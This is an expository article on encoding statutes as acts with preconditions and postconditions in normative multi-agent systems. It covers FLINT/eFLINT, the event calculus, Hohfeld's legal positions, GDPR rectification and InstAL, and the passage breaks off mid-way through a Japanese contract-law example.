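# Encoding legal norms as preconditions and postconditions in normative multi-agent systems

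## What does it mean to write a law as preconditions and postconditions?

A normative multi-agent system is a computer system in which several agents act under explicit norms that they can follow or break. An agent is a program, or a simulated person or organisation, that chooses its own actions. A norm is a rule about what agents may, must or must not do, or about what legal effect an act has. A programmer can invent the norms or take them from a statute. In the second case, someone has to encode the statute, which means writing a version of it that a computer can execute.

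One way to write a law as preconditions and postconditions is to read the statute as a set of acts and events. For each one, the encoder records the preconditions (what must hold beforehand for the rule to apply in full) and the postconditions (the facts, duties or powers that the act or event creates or ends). Much of the law already has roughly this structure. In *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013) describe norms as usually conditional, meaning that they apply in certain circumstances and have certain effects. A norm such as "everyone has the right to express an opinion" has no such circumstances, so an encoder can treat it as a rule with an empty list of preconditions.

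### Why run a law inside a simulation

Simulation is useful when the outcome depends on how multiple parties react to the rules and to each other. Checking whether one person qualifies for one benefit doesn't require it. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (Van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2026) treats simulation as one of several uses of a formalised policy, one that helps to show how enforcing the policy affects a system and the people in it. The paper distinguishes this from checking a log of past events for breaches and from searching for a plan that complies with the rules.

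In *Transition Systems for Designing and Reasoning about Norms*, Bench-Capon uses a model to test a draft norm, with an example taken from earlier work on multi-agent systems. Two trains run in opposite directions round a circular track and share one narrow tunnel. Each train is away from the tunnel, waiting to enter it, or inside it, so the pair has nine possible situations. The trains crash if both are inside. The draft norm forbids either train to stop in the tunnel, and forbids the eastbound train to enter unless the westbound train is away. Once every forbidden move is deleted from the model, no sequence of moves leads to the crash.

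The norm is therefore safe, but it may still be poor. If the westbound train has a much longer circuit, the eastbound train can wait a long time for it to get clear, and Bench-Capon concludes that the eastbound train should then have priority. This problem could not have appeared in the first, coarser model, which treated every position except waiting at the tunnel and being inside it as "away".

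Removing the forbidden actions from a model assumes that everyone complies, which legislators can seldom assume. To study compliance, a modeller keeps those actions, gives the agents their own goals, and observes who breaks the rule and when. Encoded law can also guide working software. For example, a program that shares personal data can check a proposed transfer with a component that holds the rules before sending the data.

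### A rule as a step from one state to the next

A legal simulation has normative states, just as the trains had nine situations. Each normative state is the set of legally relevant facts, duties, permissions and powers that hold at one moment. An act or event leads from one state to another. Computer scientists call the states and the steps between them a transition system. In the journal issue *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, edited by Villata (2018), Alechina, Dastani and Logan define a transition system as a set of states, a relation that fixes which state can follow which, and a list of the basic facts true in each state. In the labelled version, each step is also labelled with the name of an action.

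With a statute nobody can draw all the states by hand, so the encoder writes general rules and the computer works out the steps. Call the present normative state N. If N contains everything in the list of preconditions of an act, then the act produces

N′ = (N \ Ended) ∪ Created

In words: take the old state, remove whatever the act ends, and add whatever it creates. Everything else carries over unchanged.

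Suppose that under a town's parking by-law, the parking office grants a permit to a person who lives in the zone and has paid the fee, and the grant closes the person's application. The act of granting has two preconditions, residence and payment, and two postconditions, that a permit exists and that the application is closed. Ana lives in the zone, has applied and has paid, so she meets both preconditions.

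| Fact | Before the grant | After the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Ana lives in the zone | true | true |
| Ana has paid the fee | true | true |
| Ana has an open application | true | false |
| Ana holds a permit | false | true |

Before the point shown in the first column, Ana applied, which opened the application, and then paid, which created the fact of payment. The three acts and the states they pass through form a trace. A simulation run is a long trace in which the agents choose the acts.

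Even this example allows two mistakes. The rule does not list an open application among its preconditions, so the office could grant a permit to a resident who paid but never applied. The payment also carries over, so the office could issue a second permit next year for the same fee. A human official would be unlikely to make either mistake, but a computer will make both unless the encoder adds a precondition requiring an open application and a postcondition that uses up the payment. The encoder therefore has to decide whether the by-law itself requires an application.

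### The legal vocabulary

Ana's permit is an institutional fact, meaning that it exists only because of rules. Money and ownership are the standard examples. Andrighetto and colleagues point out that institutional facts must be tied to something physical, such as coins or title documents, so that people can observe and change them. An encoding therefore often needs counts-as rules, which give physical events their legal meaning, such as a rule that signing a form counts as granting a permit.

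We need to distinguish between an agent's physical ability, permission and legal power to act, which are often confused in everyday speech. Ana is physically able to park in the zone without a permit, but she doesn't have permission to, so doing it is a violation. A legal power is the legal ability to change someone's legal position by an act. The office has the power to grant permits, but Ana's neighbour does not, so the neighbour can't give her a permit by filling in the form.

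An agent can have the legal power to do something without having permission to do it. Andrighetto and colleagues quote the case of a priest whose church forbids him to marry a couple of mixed religion unless both partners promise to bring up their children in the faith. If he performs the ceremony without the promise, the marriage is valid and the priest may face punishment. An encoding with a single yes-or-no entry for "allowed" cannot represent that outcome, because the same act creates a valid marriage and breaches the church's rule.

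The standard classification of these positions comes from Wesley Hohfeld, an American jurist of the early twentieth century. Hohfeld complained that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things. He sorted these into pairs, so that each position one party holds has a counterpart held by another.

| One party has | The other party has | In the parking example |
|---|---|---|
| a claim | a duty | Ana can demand a decision on her application, and the office must give one |
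| a permission (Hohfeld's "privilege") | no claim to the contrary | With a permit Ana may park in the zone, and the town cannot demand that she keep out |
| a power | a liability | The office can grant Ana a permit and so change her legal position |
| an immunity | a disability | Ana's neighbour cannot cancel her permit |

"Liability" in this scheme means only that someone else can make a change that affects you, and the change may be welcome. The pairing is useful because it makes the encoder specify who owes a duty to whom. The postcondition "a duty to pay exists" is incomplete until it includes both the debtor and the person who can claim the money.

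Hohfeld also used the term "operative facts" for the facts that suffice to create a legal relation, extinguish one, or do both at once. An encoder writes down something very close to this. Hohfeld explained power as the ability to change legal relations by a voluntary act, which critics find too broad. Committing a crime is voluntary and changes the offender's legal position, yet few people would call it exercising a legal power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* sets out the philosopher Joseph Raz's narrower account, in which an act exercises a power only if the law attaches the legal change to it because people can be expected to do it just for the sake of that change. Signing a contract passes this test, but dangerous driving does not. A transition system represents both as an act followed by a new duty, so the encoder has to record the difference separately if it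 matters to the agents in a simulation.

Two kinds of legal judgement, interpretation and qualification, come before any computation. Interpretation is deciding what the text means, such as whether "lives in the zone" covers a student who is there only in term time. Qualification is deciding which legal category the facts of a case fall under, such as whether this student's room and lease make her a resident under that interpretation. Van Binsbergen and colleagues regard both as subjective work for legal experts that the parties may dispute in court. They claim only that once somebody has formalised an interpretation and the facts of the case, the step from those facts to a legal result is unambiguous. If the formalised reading of the by-law is wrong, automation will therefore repeat the error in every case it affects.

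### Where the method comes from

Computer scientists used this form before it was applied to law. In 1969 Tony Hoare proposed a notation for proving programs correct. It consists of a condition, a piece of program, and a second condition that will hold when the program finishes if the first held when it started. Two years later Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described actions in a similar way in STRIPS, a planning program built for a robot. Each action had a precondition, a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete, and the program searched for a sequence of actions that would reach a goal. Ana's permit rule has the same structure as a STRIPS action, but its subject is legal.

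Legal preconditions stop resembling physical ones when they are not met. A robot cannot push a box unless it is next to it, but an official can still sign a permit for someone who has not paid. The law then has to specify what legal effect the signature has.

A different approach translated law into logic. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) turned most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into rules of the form "A if B and C". The rules ran in an extended version of Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Sadri, then a student, wrote the translation in two months of 1983 without expert legal help. It covered about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in around 500 rules. A demonstration version, with about 150 rules on how people acquire citizenship, ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory.

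Section 1(1) of the Act, as it stood then, applied to people born in the United Kingdom on or after the day the Act came into force. It made them citizens if, at the time of birth, their father or mother was a citizen or was settled in the country. The rule defines a status that requires no application or decision, and the program needs only the date and place of birth and whether either parent was a citizen or settled. In the published example, a user asks whether Peter, born on 3 May 1983, is a citizen on 16 January 1984. The program works backwards from that question to the conditions, asks the user about Peter's father, and answers yes, under section 1(1).

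Section 1(3) differs in that it requires people to do things in a certain order. A child born in the country who missed out on citizenship under the earlier subsections became entitled to registration if, before the child grew up, a parent became a citizen or settled and somebody made an application. If the rule is written as transitions, the application creates the entitlement, and the later act of registration creates the citizenship. Sergot and colleagues didn't need to write it that way because they wanted to know a person's status on a given date, but a simulation does because its agents have to decide whether to apply.

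Even the definitions depend on time. The first version of the rule for section 1(1) concluded that a person is a citizen. When the programmers reached section 1(3), they also needed to know when a person had become a citizen and under which provision. So they changed the conclusion to "acquires citizenship on this date, by this section" and added a linking rule. Under that rule, a living person is a citizen on a given day if he or she acquired citizenship on or before that day and had not lost it by then through renunciation or a decision to deprive him or her of it.

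That linking rule contains the main idea of the event calculus, which two members of the group, Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot, published in general form in the same year. *Planning with Individuals and Relations*, in Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, defines its two basic relations. An event initiates a fact if it makes the fact true at a certain time, and terminates a fact if it makes the fact no longer true. A fact holds at a given time if some earlier event initiated it and nothing has terminated it since. With times attached, the postconditions of the parking rule are that granting the permit initiates "Ana holds a permit" and terminates "Ana has an open application".

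The condition "nothing has terminated it since" relies on an assumption that if the program finds no terminating event, none took place. The research project COHUBICOL highlights this treatment of the unknown as false in its commentary on the Nationality Act program. Sergot and colleagues thought it was safe where legislation lists every case, but not where someone might obtain the same status by a route outside the Act.

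They also saw that such a program could help drafters by deriving the consequences of rules before they come into force. They found an example themselves, but only after the Act had been drafted. An abandoned newborn counted as a citizen unless someone showed the contrary. If the parents were later identified and neither had qualified, the child's citizenship would have to be withdrawn, but the Act had no provision for that.

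In the 1990s, researchers moved from modelling one person's status to modelling many interacting agents. In 1995 Radboud Winkels and Nienke den Haan proposed using formal descriptions of the setting in which norms will operate to help draft legislation. Some two decades later, Bench-Capon counted only nine citations of the paper. Meanwhile, researchers on multi-agent systems had taken up much the same idea because they were building online marketplaces and similar systems, open to programs written by other people, and needed rules for them. Bench-Capon treats their transition diagrams as the counterpart of the 1995 proposal. From 2007 a series of seminars at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany brought the field together, and the volume from the 2012 meeting has a chapter on simulation. The older event calculus is still in use, and one formal definition of eFLINT, the language for executable norms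 that van Binsbergen and colleagues develop, is based on it.

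## How does an encoded legal act change what people may and must do?

eFLINT grew out of FLINT, the Formal Language for the Interpretation of Normative Texts, which Robert van Doesburg and Tom van Engers developed in the Netherlands. FLINT is a notation for legal experts, and eFLINT expresses much the same content as a program. In both, the encoder represents the law as acts, specifying who can do what to whom, under which conditions, and what is legally different afterwards. What people may do then depends on which conditions are currently true, and what they must do depends on the duties that earlier acts have created.

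### Frames for acts, facts and duties

A FLINT model consists of frames, which work like forms with fixed slots. An act frame has slots for the actor, the action, the object, the recipient, the preconditions, and the facts that the act creates and terminates. A fact frame describes something that can be true or false in a normative state, or an agent, object or action that the rules mention. A duty is a kind of fact with slots for its holder and claimant. *The FLINT Ontology* (Breteler, van Gessel and colleagues, 2023) adds that every duty needs at least one act that creates it, since otherwise nobody would ever have it, and at least one act that terminates it, since otherwise nobody could fulfil it.

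In one example, a library lends books to members who have no outstanding fines. Lending a book creates a fact (the member has the book on loan) and a duty (the member must return it). Returning that book terminates both.

Another library rule says that failure to return a book results in a fine. Breteler and colleagues assume that a normative state changes only when somebody acts, so they add an act that the rules never mention, in which the librarian fines the member. Its preconditions are that the member still has the book and still has the duty to return it. The act ends that duty and creates a duty to pay. Because the rules give no time limit, the librarian in this version could fine a member immediately after lending the book, though the encoder could add a time limit as a further precondition. The rules also don't say that a fine releases the member from returning the book. The encoder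 has to decide such points even when the rules don't settle them.

Ideally, a frame's slots hold fragments of the legal text. In the workflow van Binsbergen and colleagues describe in their 2026 paper, language-processing software proposes frames, and a legal expert corrects and completes them. A program then generates eFLINT code, which a software expert refines because statutes leave out details that a computer needs. In one example, a frame for celebrating a marriage has a priest as actor, and the act terminates a "marriage attempt" and creates a "valid marriage". The generated code runs, but it stores "valid marriage" as a single yes-or-no fact, so it can list any number of couples but only one marriage. The programmer can fix this by attaching each marriage to a couple or by running the rules separately for each couple.

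### What an eFLINT program contains

An eFLINT program stores a normative state as a list of the facts that are true. Some facts are listed because a user reported them or an act created them, and they stay until something terminates them. Other facts come from derivation rules. If the town derives "Ana is a resident" from her registered address, she stops being a resident as soon as that address changes, even if no act ends her status.

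The act of granting Ana's parking permit could look like this in eFLINT:

```
Act grant-permit
  Actor official
  Related to resident
  Holds when official
  Conditioned by resident, has-applied(resident), has-paid(resident)
  Creates permit(resident)
  Terminates has-applied(resident), has-paid(resident)
```

"Actor" names the kind of person who performs the act, and "Related to" names the person it affects. "Holds when" is a derivation rule, which here gives every official the power. "Conditioned by" lists the preconditions, and the last two lines are the postconditions. Unlike the earlier parking rule, this version requires an application and uses up the payment.

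An act is itself a fact in the program, so another act can create or terminate it. For example, the town council could perform one act that gives a new official the power to grant permits, and another that takes it away. eFLINT also has events, such as a house move or an earthquake, which change the state in the same way but have no actor. A duty can have zero or more violation conditions, and its holder is in breach in any state where the duty exists and at least one of those conditions is true.

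When a program contains several clauses of the same kind, they combine as follows.

| Kind of clause | How several of them combine |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | All must hold |
| Derivation rules | Any one is enough |
| Violation conditions | Any one is enough |
| Creates and Terminates | All take effect together, and creation wins a conflict |

An encoder who confuses preconditions with derivation rules changes the law. Suppose the town extends its scheme to people who run a shop in the zone. If the encoder adds a second derivation rule for eligibility, both residents and shopkeepers qualify. If the encoder instead adds "runs a shop" as a precondition, only residents who also run a shop can get a permit.

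Van Binsbergen and colleagues use an auction to show why effects must occur together. When the auctioneer ends the bidding, the act clears the item from display and deletes every bid on the displayed item. If the computer cleared the display first, it would find no displayed item and leave the old bids in place. eFLINT avoids this by computing all the effects from the state before the act.

The priority of creation matters when an act ends and creates the same fact. An encoder might write the renewal of a permit as "terminate the resident's permit, create the resident's permit". Ana still has a permit after the renewal because creation takes priority. The formula N′ = (N \ Ended) ∪ Created gives the same result because it removes facts before adding any, whereas the opposite order would leave Ana without a permit.

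### From article 16 of the GDPR to an act and a duty

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. Article 16 gives a data subject, the person the data describe, the right to have the controller correct inaccurate data "without undue delay". The controller is the organisation responsible for using the data. It may have processors, which store or use data on its behalf.

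In *eFLINT*, van Binsbergen, Liu and colleagues (2020) interpret the right to rectification as two powers and a duty. The data subject has the power to demand rectification, which creates a duty for the controller. The controller has the power to end that duty once its processors use accurate data. The code also contains an event for undue delay.

| Part of the encoding | Parties | Condition | Effect |
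|---|---|---|---|
| Act: demand rectification | Data subject to controller | A processor uses inaccurate data about the subject for the controller's purpose | Creates the duty to rectify |
| Duty: rectify | Controller owes it to data subject | In breach once the state contains an undue delay | None by itself |
| Event: undue delay | None acting | The duty still exists | Adds the undue delay to the state |
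| Act: confirm rectification | Controller to data subject | All processors use accurate data about the subject for that purpose | Ends the duty and removes the delay |

Article 16 does not mention a demand. In this encoding, though, a bank that discovers a wrong address by itself has no duty under the article until the customer asks for a correction. Article 5 separately requires controllers to take reasonable steps to correct inaccurate data, so a fuller encoding would need a rule for that. The encoding of article 16 includes article 5's link between accuracy and the purpose of the processing, but it omits article 16's second sentence, on completing incomplete data.

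Suppose Ana moves house. Her bank is the controller, and its processor still uses her old address for customer checks. Somebody reports the move as an event, which ends the fact that the old address is accurate for this purpose and creates the corresponding fact for the new one. Four states follow.

| State | What has just happened | May Ana demand rectification? | Must the bank rectify? | May the bank confirm rectification? |
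|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana moved | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Ana demanded rectification | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | The delay became undue | Yes | Yes, and it is in breach | No |
| 4 | The processor switched to the new address | No | Yes, and it is still in breach | Yes |

In state 1 Ana has a new power, although nobody has performed an act to give it to her. The program derives this power from the facts that the old address is inaccurate and that the processor is using it. Her demand leads to state 2 and creates the duty. She could repeat the demand, but that would change nothing, since a state cannot contain the same duty twice.

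The bank still has its duty in state 4, even though the address is now correct. Only the act of confirming rectification ends the duty, and the bank has not yet performed it. When it does, the duty and the undue delay disappear from the state, but the trace still contains the earlier breach. In the 2020 paper's terms, a trace is action-compliant if every act in it was permitted at the time, and duty-compliant if no state in it contains a breach of duty. This trace is action-compliant but not duty-compliant.

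Running the example also exposes gaps in the encoding. No rule in the published fragment ends the processor's use of the old address, so the user has to enter that change by hand. The condition for confirming rectification is true if no processor uses any data about Ana, so the bank could end its duty by deleting her address instead of correcting it. The GDPR deals with erasure in article 17, and someone would have to decide whether deletion satisfies a request for correction.

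A working system must also determine when a legal act has occurred. *Prototyping regulated systems* (Van Binsbergen, 2021) presents a multi-agent prototype of the checks that banks must make on their customers, part of a wider case study that the research group carried out with ABN AMRO and ING. Agents representing clients, employees and banks exchange ordinary messages, and a translation layer turns some of these into legal acts. When a client agent tells its bank about a new country, the program treats the message as a demand for rectification. A real customer who reports a move may not mean to start a legal claim, but the programmer has decided in advance to treat every client's message this way. The prototype uses a timer to trigger the event of undue delay, but it does not settle how long a delay must be to count as undue.

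### The same rules in dynamic logic

A lawyer can see from a FLINT frame what an act requires and changes, but the original notation had no exact mathematical meaning. *Formalizing flint* (Van Gessel and Goossens, 2025) proposes one based on propositional dynamic logic. Computer scientists designed this logic to reason about what programs do, and it works equally well for acts. The proposal uses these symbols.

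| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| φ | A statement about a state, such as "Ana has paid" |
| α | An act, such as granting Ana's permit |
| [α]φ | After every possible performance of α from this state, φ is true |
| ⊥ | A statement that is false in every state |
| ¬ | Not |
| ↔ | Exactly when |
| G | In every state of the system |

The formula for preconditions is

G(φ ↔ ¬[α]⊥)

The part [α]⊥ means that a contradiction is true after every performance of α. A contradiction is never true, so [α]⊥ holds only in states where nobody can perform α. Its negation, ¬[α]⊥, means that somebody can. The whole formula therefore means that, in every state, α can be performed exactly when φ is true. For the permit, φ is "Ana is a resident, has applied and has paid".

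The formula needs the G because a formula of dynamic logic is true or false in one particular state. Without the G, it might specify the conditions for a permit on Monday but not on Tuesday. The formula uses a two-way arrow because the complete list of preconditions is both necessary and sufficient for a permit, whereas a single precondition, such as being a resident, is only necessary.

The formula [α]φ, with α as the grant and φ as "Ana has a permit", is too weak to express a postcondition for two reasons. First, it requires Ana to have a permit after the grant but allows anything else to change as well, so it would still be true if granting her permit also cancelled her neighbour's. Second, it is true whenever α is impossible, because no performance of α could make it false. If Ana has not paid, "after every grant, Ana owns the town hall" is true because there are no grants.

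Van Gessel and Goossens therefore introduce a new operator, ▶. The formula α ▶ φ means that whenever α occurs, φ is true in the next state, and every statement independent of φ keeps its truth value. For the permit, φ is "Ana has a permit, has no open application and has no unused payment". Her address and her neighbour's permit don't appear in φ, so they don't change.

Researchers in artificial intelligence have long known the difficulty of stating what stays unchanged as the frame problem, where "frame" has nothing to do with FLINT's forms. An encoder who had only [α]φ would need an extra statement for every fact that each act leaves alone. With 20 acts and 100 facts, that could mean nearly 2,000 statements. Goossens (2024), in *Formalizing the FLINT Ontology*, covers them all with one axiom:

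(α ▶ φ) → G((p → [α]p) ∧ (¬p → [α]¬p)), for every basic fact p that does not occur in φ

If φ lists the exact postconditions of α, then performing α in any state does not change whether a basic fact outside that list is true.

The axiom works only if the list is definite, so Goossens allows only basic facts and their negations as postconditions, joined by "and". An act cannot have the postcondition "Ana gets a permit or a refund", because the next state would be uncertain. He proves that the axioms are sound (they yield only correct conclusions) and complete (they yield all of them) for a version without duties or named individuals. He leaves the proofs for the version with individuals to later work.

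Goossens's logic and eFLINT treat derived facts differently. Suppose the by-law counts every permit holder as a "zone user". eFLINT recomputes derived facts after each act, so Ana becomes a zone user as soon as she has a permit. In the logic, if "zone user" is a basic fact and the encoder forgets to list it as a postcondition, the axiom keeps it false for Ana. The encoder must either list it or write "has a permit" wherever the law refers to zone users.

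The logic treats duties as a further kind of basic fact. The formula □α means that there is a duty to perform α, and Goossens compares each state's duties to a to-do list. Performing α always removes □α from the list. In his example of a speeding fine, the preconditions are a registered speeding violation and a police officer dealing with it. The postconditions are a fine and a duty to pay it. The simple version of the logic cannot express who was speeding or who must pay, so it cannot distinguish two speeding drivers. The version with individuals can distinguish them because it gives each duty a holder and a claimant.

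### Can acts and consequences replace "forbidden"?

Most formal work on norms uses deontic logic, which has operators for "obligatory", "permitted" and "forbidden". Van Gessel and Goossens present FLINT as an alternative. Where a statute forbids something, they would encode the conditions under which an official can respond, such as by imposing a fine, and the consequences of that response. Breteler and colleagues argue that a description of all the acts open to each agent already covers violations and sanctions.

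Their approach suits people who have to carry out a procedure. An act frame for a speeding fine specifies what an officer does next and what a driver can expect, which a bare statement that speeding is forbidden does not. Ordinary deontic logic also has no acts, events or passage of time, as van Binsbergen and colleagues point out, so it cannot easily express how a demand from Ana gives her bank a new duty.

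Legal philosophers have long objected that this treatment removes the difference between a fine and a charge. A driver may have to pay money for speeding or for using a toll road. H. L. A. Hart made this point in *The Concept of Law* (1961) against theories that reduce law to instructions to officials about sanctions. The difference matters in a simulation, where a law-abiding agent should avoid speeding but has no legal reason to avoid the toll road.

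Goossens himself gives further reasons for doubt. His logic has no duty to refrain from an act. Performing a required act fulfils the duty, whereas performing a forbidden one breaches a duty that usually continues, and the to-do list cannot represent this. Without duties to refrain, the logic also cannot express Hohfeld's privilege, which is the absence of such a duty. Goossens gives the example of an author who needs to know, while submitting a paper, that it must not go to two journals at once. He uses it to answer the objection that a list of everything people must not do would be enormous and would seldom help anyone through a procedure.

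Some rules involve no act at all. When Goossens encodes noughts and crosses, he has trouble with the rule that the first player to get three marks in a row wins. In the real game the third mark is enough, but in his version somebody has to declare a winner, and a losing player might never do so. He suggests having a referee or the computer declare it. This works, but it adds an official whom the rules don't mention.

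Deontic logic can also express a conflict in which one rule permits an act and another forbids it. eFLINT treats a prohibition as the absence of a permission, so a program cannot make the same act both permitted and forbidden. According to van Binsbergen and colleagues, the language in effect gives prohibitions priority over permissions. An encoder who wants a different outcome has to resolve the conflict while writing the rules.

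FLINT still relies on deontic ideas. It drops "forbidden" as a basic term but keeps duties, which neither Breteler and colleagues nor Goossens reduce to anything simpler. In Goossens's logic, an unfulfilled duty has no consequences unless some other act has it as a precondition. That may be enough for an office that processes applications, but a simulation of people who might break the law also needs to record violations, even if no official ever responds. eFLINT flags breaches of duty and acts performed without permission, while still letting unpermitted acts take effect. Simulations can therefore represent powers and procedures well as acts and consequences, but they also need an explicit notion of violation.

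### The Dutch data exchange

Most uses of eFLINT so far have been experiments and prototypes. The main exception is the Products and Data Exchange (PDX), a Dutch platform, released in October 2025, where organisations offer, exchange and process datasets. It is part of a data-driven innovation programme that the Dutch infrastructure ministry manages. The company Abykys built the component that checks transactions against the programme's governance rules and the GDPR. The GDPR checks focus on purpose limitation, requiring the controller and the processor to agree on a lawful purpose for using the data.

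The version of the rules in force on 23 April 2026 had 1,543 lines, not counting comments and blank lines, while each of the three rule sets in the earlier banking study had fewer than 100. Van Binsbergen and colleagues timed the PDX rules on a sample of Abykys's test scenarios, which had 0 to 49 statements. They used two interpreters, the programs that run eFLINT code. The older reference interpreter works through a scenario one state at a time. The newer one, which Abykys uses, translates the rules and the scenario into answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver (here, Clingo) computes every consistent outcome of a set of rules.

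| Test scenario | Clingo-based interpreter | Reference interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.47 seconds | 15.5 seconds |
| Intermediate | 1.15 seconds | 15.4 seconds |
| Most complex (49 statements) | 3.71 seconds | 19.5 seconds |

The newer interpreter was about 33 times as fast on the simple scenario but only about five times as fast on the most complex one. The reference interpreter needed about 15 seconds for both of the easier scenarios, which suggests it spends most of that time on the rules. The newer interpreter's time depends much more on the scenario, and on the most complex one it spent 97% in the reasoning stage.

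Van Binsbergen and colleagues consider these speeds sufficient for checking data transactions in the PDX. But a large simulation in which 1,000 agents each performed 50 acts would produce a trace of 50,000 steps, about a thousand times as many as in the longest test. The Clingo-based interpreter also needs the whole scenario before it starts, whereas simulated agents need to see the result of one act before they choose the next. For now, users can only work around this by storing the growing scenario themselves and calling the interpreter again after each change.

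## When a condition is not met, is the act impossible, invalid or unlawful?

If an official tries to grant Ana a permit when she hasn't paid, the missing payment could make the grant physically impossible, leave it without legal effect, or make it unlawful but still legally effective. Whoever encodes the rule has to choose whether the condition limits physical ability, legal power or permission.

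### Three ways for a condition to limit an act

| The condition limits | Everyday example | If someone tries without it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical ability | A landlord needs the keys to a flat in order to hand them over | No handover takes place |
| Legal power | In England, a person making a will normally needs two witnesses to the signature | The person signs a document, but it is not a valid will |
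| Permission | In England, a landlord needs a licence to let certain shared houses | The tenancy is valid, but the landlord commits an offence |

Suppose a modeller wants to know how many landlords would let shared houses without a licence. If the encoding makes a licence necessary for the physical act of letting, unlicensed landlords cannot let their houses, and the simulation shows perfect compliance. If it makes a licence necessary for the legal power to let, unlicensed landlords can still hand over keys and collect money, but their tenants have no tenancy and so no right to stay. The simulation would then treat these tenants as squatters, which real tenants of unlicensed landlords are not.

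The rule that a will needs witnesses determines whether the will is valid. If the rule is encoded only as a limit on permission, a will without witnesses still takes effect, and the house goes to the wrong heirs. If it is encoded as a limit on physical ability, no agent can ever sign an invalid will, so the simulation leaves out the disputes that begin when a family finds one.

In *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, Artikis, Sergot and Pitt distinguish impossible, invalid and unlawful acts by describing a society of agents on four levels: the agents' physical capabilities; their powers; their permissions, prohibitions and obligations; and sanctions. They find no fixed relationship between power and permission.

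A priest who validly marries a couple against his church's rules has a power without permission. *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question*, by Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich, points out that the same is true of ordained priests who leave the priesthood. Smoking, by contrast, needs permission in some places but never a legal power, because lighting a cigarette isn't a way of changing anyone's legal position.

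Sileno and colleagues observe that computer systems generally treat a lack of permission as a lack of power. If an administrator doesn't give a user the privilege to delete records, for example, the database refuses the user's command, and no unlawful deletion occurs. This is a sensible way to protect a database but a poor model of most law. Even on a digital market that checks every transaction in advance, traders can carry out a fraudulent scheme, partly because some of it may take place outside the system. The fraud is possible even though it is prohibited, and people usually discover it only afterwards.

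### How a physical event becomes a legal one

In *Human Social Reality and Language*, the philosopher John Searle gives counts-as rules the form "X counts as Y in context C". These rules can build on one another. Making certain noises counts as uttering an English sentence, and uttering certain sentences counts as making a promise. Making some promises counts as entering a contract, and entering one kind of contract counts as getting married.

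Searle later identified cases that the formula does not fit. Founding a corporation doesn't give a new status to any existing object, since no building or group of people becomes the corporation. A group can also start treating someone as its boss without any earlier rule about how to choose one. Neither case is a serious problem for someone encoding a statute, because the statute supplies the rule and an encoding can attach it to an event instead of an object. For example, registering the right documents counts as founding the corporation, with the postcondition that the corporation exists.

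Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot applied the idea to legal power in 1996. Artikis and colleagues explain this account with a meeting at which banging the table with a mallet counts as closing the meeting, but only if the person holding the mallet has the power to close it. If anyone else bangs the table, the meeting continues. An encoding therefore needs to represent banging the table and closing the meeting as separate acts.

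Everyday language often uses one phrase for both a physical act and a legal act. "Bob made a bid" can mean that Bob raised his hand or that the price went up. Artikis and colleagues use "valid" to separate the two, so Bob's bid is valid only if he had the power to make it at that moment. In a simulation, the agent chooses the physical act, and the rules determine whether a legal act follows. An agent can therefore wrongly believe that it has cancelled a contract.

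### InstAL

InstAL is a language for writing such rules. Padget, Elakehal and colleagues (2016) call each set of rules an institution. As in eFLINT, an institution's normative state is a list of the facts that are true.

An InstAL program distinguishes between outside events and institutional events. Outside events ("exogenous" events in InstAL) happen in the world, such as a delivery, a spoken notice or the arrival of a deadline. Institutional events happen only because of the rules, such as the valid cancellation of a contract. Two relations connect the events to the state:

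G : X × E → 2^E_inst

C : X × E → 2^F × 2^F

X stands for the possible conditions on the current state, E for all events, E_inst for the institutional events and F for the facts. 2^F is the set of all sets of facts. The generation relation G, which contains the counts-as rules, takes a condition and an event and gives the institutional events that follow. The consequence relation C takes the same inputs and gives two sets of facts, one to add to the state and one to remove.

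Every outside event moves the institution forward by one step, which the computer works out in two stages.

1. It applies the generation rules, first to the outside event and then to the institutional events that result, until no new ones appear. It leaves out any institutional event that lacks power. It also adds a violation for each event that lacks permission and for each obligation whose deadline has arrived.
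2. It applies the consequence rules to all of these events together and updates the state.

Power, permission and obligation are themselves facts in the state, so events can create and end them.

| Fact | Meaning | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| pow(e) | There is power for institutional event e | Without this fact, e does not occur |
| perm(e) | There is permission for event e | Without this fact, e can still occur, but a violation occurs with it |
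| obl(e, d, v) | Event e must occur before deadline d | If d comes first, violation v occurs. The obligation ends in either case |

InstAL's *Guide* illustrates the obligation with companies bidding for a building contract. When Alice registers as a bidder, she becomes obliged to submit her bid (e) before submissions close (d). If she doesn't, a late-submission violation occurs (v). The close of submissions also ends her power and her permission to submit. A bid sent the next day has no legal effect and is also a violation.

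Even people who know the language well can confuse power with permission. According to Padget and colleagues, an event that lacks permission causes a violation, and only a lack of power stops the legal effect. The guide instead states that an outside event generates an institutional event only if it is both permitted and empowered, though a note in the same sentence marks this as needing revision.

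InstAL has no special fact for physical ability. Outside events arrive from the simulated world, and the institution interprets them. Either the simulation has to prevent impossible events, or the encoder has to add the physical condition to a counts-as rule. In the second case, an agent can "hand over" goods it doesn't have, and the program treats this as an act without legal effect.

Padget and colleagues describe how an institution can run alongside simulated agents. The institution receives each action, works out the new state and reports any new obligations to the agents, who then decide whether to comply. It records violations but leaves any punishment to the agents.

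### The undelivered jewellery

*Legal Modelling and Reasoning using Institutions* (De Vos, Padget and Satoh, 2011) uses InstAL to encode a problem in Japanese contract law about whether a buyer's cancellation was valid. The buyer agreed to pay one million yen for a piece of jewellery, with payment and delivery both due on 30 September at the seller's home. The buyer paid, but the seller did not hand over the jewellery. The buyer demanded delivery by 14 October, received nothing, and cancelled the contract on 15 October.

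Under article 555 of the Japanese Civil Code, a sale becomes effective when one party promises to transfer a property right and the other promises to pay for it. Under article 541, in the version that De Vos and colleagues encoded, if one party fails to perform, the other can demand performance and set a reasonable period for it. If the first party offers no performance within that period, the other "may cancel the contract".

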